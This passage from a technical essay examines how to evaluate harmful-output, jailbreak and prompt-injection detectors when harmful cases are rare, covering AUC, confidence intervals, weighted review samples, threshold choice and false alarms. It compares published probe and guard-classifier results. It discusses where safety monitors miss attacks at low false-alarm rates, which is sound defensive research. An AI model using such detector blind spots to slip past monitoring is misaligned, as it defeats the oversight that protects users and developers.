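The weights remove most of the bias but make the estimate much more variable, because the five low-scoring positives largely determine it. Its standard error is about 0.086, the same as for 14 positives drawn at random from all harmful outputs. The random sample also has a 0.6% chance of containing no low-scoring positives, which would bring the estimate back to 0.995.

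The targeted review of 59,500 outputs finds 105 positives, compared with about 12 in a random sample of the same size, but it gains little precision. A tester also has to include the weights when calculating the interval, because ordinary DeLong treats the 105 positives as equally informative and would give an interval that is far too narrow.

Tan and Heagerty select records by a readily available marker related to the outcome instead of by the score under test. To study vertebral fractures, they used diagnosis codes to choose which radiology reports doctors should read. Fractures appeared in 10% of a representative sample but in 47% of a sample in which half the patients had such a code. A developer could use keywords, user complaints or a second detector in the same way.

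Suppose a marker flags 40% of harmful outputs and 5% of benign ones, as in one of Tan and Heagerty's examples. The table compares reviews of equal size, each large enough to find ten positives if reviewers chose outputs at random. The effective number of positives is the square of the sum of their weights, divided by the sum of their squared weights. The formula assumes that placement values vary as much among positives with the marker as among those without it.

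| Marker catches | Reviewed outputs that have the marker | Positives found | Effective number of positives |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| No marker used | Random selection | 10 | 10 |
| 40% | Half | 43 | 8.5 |
| 40% | Three-quarters | 62 | 4.3 |
| 90% | Half | 91 | 36 |

With the weaker marker, finding more positives makes the AUC estimate less precise. Most harmful outputs lack the marker, so the few that reviewers find among the unmarked outputs get very large weights. Tan and Heagerty found a similar pattern in simulations where 5% of records had the outcome. The variance was about the same as under random sampling when half the reviewed records had the marker, and noticeably higher when three-quarters did. With fewer than about 150 reviewed records, the weighted estimate was also visibly biased.

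They found that a marker with few false alarms is especially useful for training a classifier. To estimate the AUC, the marker also has to catch most of the positives. Otherwise, the positives it misses, which carry large weights, will account for most of the uncertainty.

The weights are correct only if the chance of review depends entirely on recorded information, such as the score and the marker. *Receiver operating characteristic curve analysis with non-ignorable missing disease status* (Hu, Yu and Li, 2024) describes an Alzheimer's study where this condition may have failed, because only some of the people who took a screening test received a full diagnosis and the selection may have depended on the disease itself. Similarly, if reviewers mostly read outputs that users complained about, a harmful output may have a higher chance of review than a benign one with the same score.

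Hu and colleagues let the chance of verification depend on the true disease status and estimate that dependence with a logistic model. But the true status is missing for every unverified patient, so the correction relies on the assumed form of the model. Five positives would be too few to fit a model with so many unknowns. A developer can more simply record complaints and use them as a marker. Reviewers then read random samples of outputs with and without complaints, and the weights account for the different sampling rates.

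### How much one label can change

Even a well-designed review can produce wrong labels, and with five positives a single change can have a large effect.

| Change to the five-positive example | Estimated AUC | DeLong 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.930 | 0.816 to 1.043 |
| Lowest-ranked positive turns out to be benign | 0.987 | 0.968 to 1.006 |
| Reviewers find a sixth positive at the median benign score | 0.858 | 0.690 to 1.026 |

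With m positives, removing one with placement value V changes the AUC by (AUC − V)/(m − 1), and adding one changes it by (V − AUC)/(m + 1). With 100 positives, adding one that scores at the median of the negatives would lower an AUC of 0.930 by only 0.004.

A sixth positive at the median could be a real failure of the detector or a labelling mistake. Benign outputs that reviewers mislabel at random have an average placement value of 0.5. When harm is very rare, such mistakes can outnumber the real cases. Suppose 100 of a million outputs are harmful, and reviewers find them all but also mislabel 0.1% of the benign outputs. They will report about 1,100 positives, only 100 of them real, and a perfect detector will have a measured AUC of about 0.55.

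Credit labels can also depend on judgement, because a bank may record a default when it considers a borrower unlikely to pay. In its guide to internal models, the European Central Bank (ECB, 2026) expects banks to give clear instructions for such decisions and to check regularly that different people do not label cases in systematically different ways.

A second reviewer should read every confirmed positive and a random sample of negatives from each score level, without seeing the scores or the first reviewer's labels. Reading every positive takes little time because there are few of them. Rechecking only the positives that the detector ranked low would remove labelling errors that lower the AUC but leave those that raise it.

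## What a good AUC leaves unknown about an alarm threshold

A deployed detector usually works at one threshold and raises an alarm for every output that scores above it. Since almost all outputs are benign, even a 1% false alarm rate produces about 10,000 false alarms a day in a service with a million daily outputs. *TWGuard* reports from field experience that false alarms can substantially degrade the user experience and increase maintenance costs.

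AUC gives very little weight to false alarm rates below 1%. It is the average detection rate over all false alarm rates from 0 to 1, so that range can contribute at most 0.01. A detector that catches no harmful outputs until the false alarm rate reaches 1%, and all of them after that, has an AUC of 0.99. A detector that ranks 80% of harmful outputs first and the rest at random has an AUC of only 0.90. Yet if the false alarm rate has to stay below 1%, the second detector catches 80% of harmful outputs and the first catches none, despite its higher AUC.

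### Similar AUCs, different detection rates

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) found large differences of this kind among detectors of harmful prompts. The study fitted three types of supervised probe to the internal activations of 12 small language models, using 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts. It then tested the probes and four publicly available safety classifiers on 670 harmful and 750 benign prompts. The figures for the probes are averages over the 12 models.

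| Detector | AUC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probe trained to maximise AUC | 0.982 | 0.797 |
| Mean-difference probe | 0.975 | 0.706 |
| Angle-based probe | 0.962 | 0.607 |
| WildGuard | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.994 | 0.932 |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 0.576 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.939 | 0.304 |

All three types of probe have an average AUC above 0.96. But even among models where the mean-difference probe's AUC exceeded 0.96, its detection rate ranged from 0.530 to 0.869.

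Part of this contrast comes from the AUC scale. The two models at the ends of that range have AUCs of 0.961 and 0.989, which look close, but the probe misorders 3.9% of pairs on the first and 1.1% on the second. If scores were normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, those AUCs would imply detection rates of 0.57 and 0.82, so AUC would have predicted most of the gap.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on twelve families of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On Llama-3, a detector called MTK had a mean AUC of 0.962 but caught only 17% of attacks at a target false alarm rate of 1%. A simple linear probe had a lower AUC, 0.938, but caught 42%. Choosing the detector with the higher AUC would therefore have meant missing more attacks at that target rate.

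Detection of a single family of attacks can depend even more on the threshold. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11% of one family at a false alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of it at 7.6%. The prompts in this family share one underlying request and differ mainly in the text added at the end, so their scores probably lie close together. A small change in the threshold can then move nearly all of them from missed to caught.

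### Three out of five

In the example with 5 harmful and 1,000 benign outputs, a 1% false alarm rate allows ten false alarms. A threshold just above the eleventh-highest benign score catches three of the five harmful outputs, a detection rate of 0.6.

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the detection rate at which catching three or more out of five would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which catching three or fewer would have that probability. The resulting 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 0.95, which includes both ShieldGemma's detection rate of 0.304 and Llama Guard 3's 0.932.

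The interval narrows slowly as the number of positives grows. It would run from 0.26 to 0.88 for 6 out of 10, from 0.36 to 0.81 for 12 out of 20, and from 0.45 to 0.74 for 30 out of 50. These intervals assume that the positives are independent, so they would be too narrow if outputs shared a template.

Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, tests a detector that labels retrieved text as safe, suspicious or malicious. It labelled 97.4% of 659 test records correctly, but only one of the six suspicious records. Rai gives a Wilson interval of 0.03 to 0.56 for recall on the suspicious class and calls the estimate too noisy to trust. The exact interval is wider, from 0.004 to 0.64.

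The consequences of the misses depend on which labels trigger an alarm. The detector labelled four of the five misses as malicious, so if both labels trigger an alarm, it caught five out of six. The exact interval for that rate is 0.36 to 0.996.

With so few positives, the detection rate can change only in large steps. Software that interpolates between those steps can report rates that no threshold achieves. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) traces one such error to code that interpolated between thresholds. The code reported a false alarm rate of 50% for a simple classifier that had flagged 23 of 1,500 benign cases, or 1.5%. Counting the cases above the threshold avoids this error.

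### How well the tester knows the false alarm rate

The thousand benign outputs give a much narrower interval for the false alarm rate, from 0.5% to 1.8%. The upper limit is still almost four times the lower one, which matters when false alarms greatly outnumber correct ones. Adding benign outputs would narrow this interval substantially, unlike the interval for the AUC. With 1,000 false alarms among 100,000 benign outputs, it would run from 0.94% to 1.06%.

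A shortage of benign cases can also make the detection rate uncertain. For one of Llorente-Saguer's models, the best probe had a detection rate of 0.718 at 1% false alarms, with a bootstrap interval from 0.455 to 0.840. With a fixed threshold, the 670 harmful prompts would have given an interval of about 0.68 to 0.75. But the threshold depended on a few high-scoring benign prompts, because 1% of the 750 benign prompts is between seven and eight. The AUC interval for the same probe was only 0.975 to 0.986.

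These calculations apply only to traffic like the test data. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate on a curated set of benign instructions. MTK's false alarm rate on prompts from real users ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model. When they reset the threshold on real-user prompts for Llama-2, the average detection rate fell from 0.965 to 0.570.

Similarly, if a model update raises every score by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, but more outputs cross a fixed threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) therefore measures the false alarm rate at the old threshold separately from the AUC.

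### Choosing the threshold on the same positives

The exact interval assumes that the tester chose the threshold without looking at the harmful outputs. Suppose the tester puts it just below the third-highest harmful score. This choice guarantees a detection rate of 0.6 in the test, but the rate for new harmful outputs averages only 0.5. The five harmful scores from the test leave six gaps where a new one could fall, all equally likely if the outputs are independent, and only three of those gaps are above the threshold.

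If a test has m positives, a threshold just below the k-th highest of their scores catches k/m of the positives in the test and, on average, k/(m + 1) of new harmful outputs. With five positives, a threshold low enough to catch all of them would catch five-sixths of new harmful outputs on average.

Medical screening has the same problem. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* drew samples from a large database and chose the best cutoff in each. This overstated the detection rate by 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people, and by 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. Only some of the people in each sample had depression, so there were fewer positives than these totals.

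A developer can avoid this bias by setting the threshold from benign outputs alone, but the rule must specify one exact threshold. In the example, the third harmful output scores between the tenth and eleventh benign ones. Any threshold between those two benign scores gives exactly ten false alarms, but it catches either two or three harmful outputs, depending on which side of the third harmful output's score it falls. A tester who chooses the threshold after seeing which one catches more brings the bias back.

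### How many alarms are correct

The share of alarms that are correct, also called precision or positive predictive value, depends on how common harm is. Let D be the detection rate, F the false alarm rate and p the share of outputs that are harmful. Then

share of alarms that are correct = p × D / (p × D + (1 − p) × F).

If 1 in 1,000 outputs is harmful, a million outputs contain 1,000 harmful ones. With a detection rate of D = 0.6 and a false alarm rate of F = 0.01, the detector catches 600 of them and raises 9,990 false alarms, so 5.7% of alarms are correct. If only 1 in 100,000 is harmful, the detector catches six and raises about 10,000 false alarms. The table shows the results of applying the same formula to the interval for the detection rate, with the false alarm rate held at 1%.

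| Share of outputs that are harmful | Correct alarms if D = 0.15 | If D = 0.60 | If D = 0.95 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4% | 5.7% | 8.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.015% | 0.060% | 0.095% |

Including the uncertainty in the false alarm rate widens the range at 1 in 1,000 to between 0.8% and 16.5%. One limit of that range combines the least favourable ends of two 95% intervals and the other combines the most favourable ends, so the range's coverage is at least 90%.

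Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, rearranges the formula to show that for half of all alarms to be correct, D/F must equal the number of benign cases per harmful one. In the example D/F is 60, but it would have to be 999 if 1 in 1,000 outputs were harmful and 99,999 if 1 in 100,000 were. With a detection rate of 0.6, a ratio of 99,999 requires a false alarm rate of six in a million. To show that the rate is that low, a tester would need about 500,000 benign outputs with no false alarms. In the example, a threshold high enough to avoid all false alarms catches only one of the five harmful outputs.

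A low share of correct alarms can be acceptable if checking an alarm takes little effort, as in Anthropic's search for unauthorized access, where a model reviewed the selected transcripts. It would be unacceptable if every alarm blocked a user.

The developer can also measure this share directly after deployment. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen alarms and found 57 harmful outputs, the 95% interval would be 4.3% to 7.3%. This is much more precise than a calculation from five positives, but it gives no information about harmful outputs that triggered no alarm.

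### Why the AUC does not change with the base rate

The AUC stays the same when the mix of harmful and harmless outputs changes, because each axis of the ROC curve is a rate within a single class. The share of alarms that are correct uses counts from both classes, so it changes with the mix. In the example's test set, where about 0.5% of outputs are harmful, 3 of 13 alarms (23%) are correct. That figure would badly overstate the share in traffic where harm is much rarer.

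*Post-discharge suicide prediction among US veterans* adjusted its share of correct alarms because its test data contained a higher proportion of suicides than the general patient population. According to Pollanen, when a score has an AUC of 0.70, about 70% of its alarms are correct if half of all cases are positive, but only about 10% are correct if 3% of cases are positive.

### Whether to replace AUC

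*On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (Baker, Bosch and colleagues, 2024) defends AUC against a paper that blamed it for poor practice in high-stakes prediction. Baker and colleagues argue that misusing a single measure would be a problem whichever measure analysts chose. AUC has the same meaning and chance level (0.5) in every dataset, which helps with comparisons, and its confidence intervals are easy to calculate. Baker and colleagues also note that real data shift, so performance at thresholds near the chosen one still matters.

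AUC is also more precise than a detection rate when positives are few, because it uses each positive's rank, while a detection rate depends only on whether each positive is above the threshold. In the example, DeLong's standard error for the AUC is 0.058. The same calculation for the detection rate, using 1 for each output caught and 0 for each one missed, gives 0.245.

The main argument for other measures is that AUC, however precisely estimated, may be the wrong quantity. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) argues that averages hide performance at very low false alarm rates. It cites privacy research in which attacks looked strong on average but failed completely at realistic thresholds. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports AUC and detection rates at false alarm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. Llorente-Saguer recommends reporting both kinds of measure, while Tehabsim and colleagues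 would make AUC secondary.

Partial AUC is a compromise that measures the area under only part of the ROC curve, such as the part with false alarm rates below 1%. Dividing that area by 0.01 gives the average detection rate over this range. In the example, the detection rate is 0.2 up to a false alarm rate of 0.2%, and 0.4 from there to 1%, so the average is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.36. A detector that guesses at random would average 0.005. The standard error is about 0.22, nearly as large as for the detection rate, because three of the five harmful outputs add nothing to the area.

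*What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) recommends the area under the precision-recall curve for rare events. This curve plots the share of alarms that are correct against the detection rate. Average precision, a common estimate of this area, averages the share of correct alarms at each positive's position in the ranking. In the example, it is (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/13 + 4/44 + 5/305)/5 = 0.37. It also depends on the mix of harmful and benign outputs, and would be roughly 0.7 if the tester kept only 100 randomly chosen benign outputs.

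The next table shows how much each measure depends on a single harmful output.

| Measure | All five positives | Without the highest-ranked | Without the lowest-ranked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AUC | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Detection rate at 1% false alarms | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Partial AUC up to 1%, rescaled | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Average precision | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.46 |

AUC changes least in both cases. Average precision falls by more than half without the highest-ranked output, which supplies 0.20 of its 0.37.

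*An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (Nikolopoulos, 2025) proposes measures for rare events. The main one is D/(α × F + 1 − α), where α sets how heavily false alarms count. The formula leaves out the base rate, so the best threshold does not change as events become rarer. Nikolopoulos also claims that AUC approaches 1 as events become rarer. That cannot happen if the score distributions within each class stay the same, so the rise in AUC in the paper's simulations must have another cause.

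The shortage of positives remains when the base rate is left out, because D is still estimated from the same five harmful outputs. In the example, with α = 0.5, the measure equals 1.54 both at the threshold that catches four harmful outputs with a 4% false alarm rate and at the one that catches all five with a 30% rate. Ranking one more or one fewer benign output above the fifth harmful output would break this tie, so the recommended false alarm rate could be either 4% or 30%.
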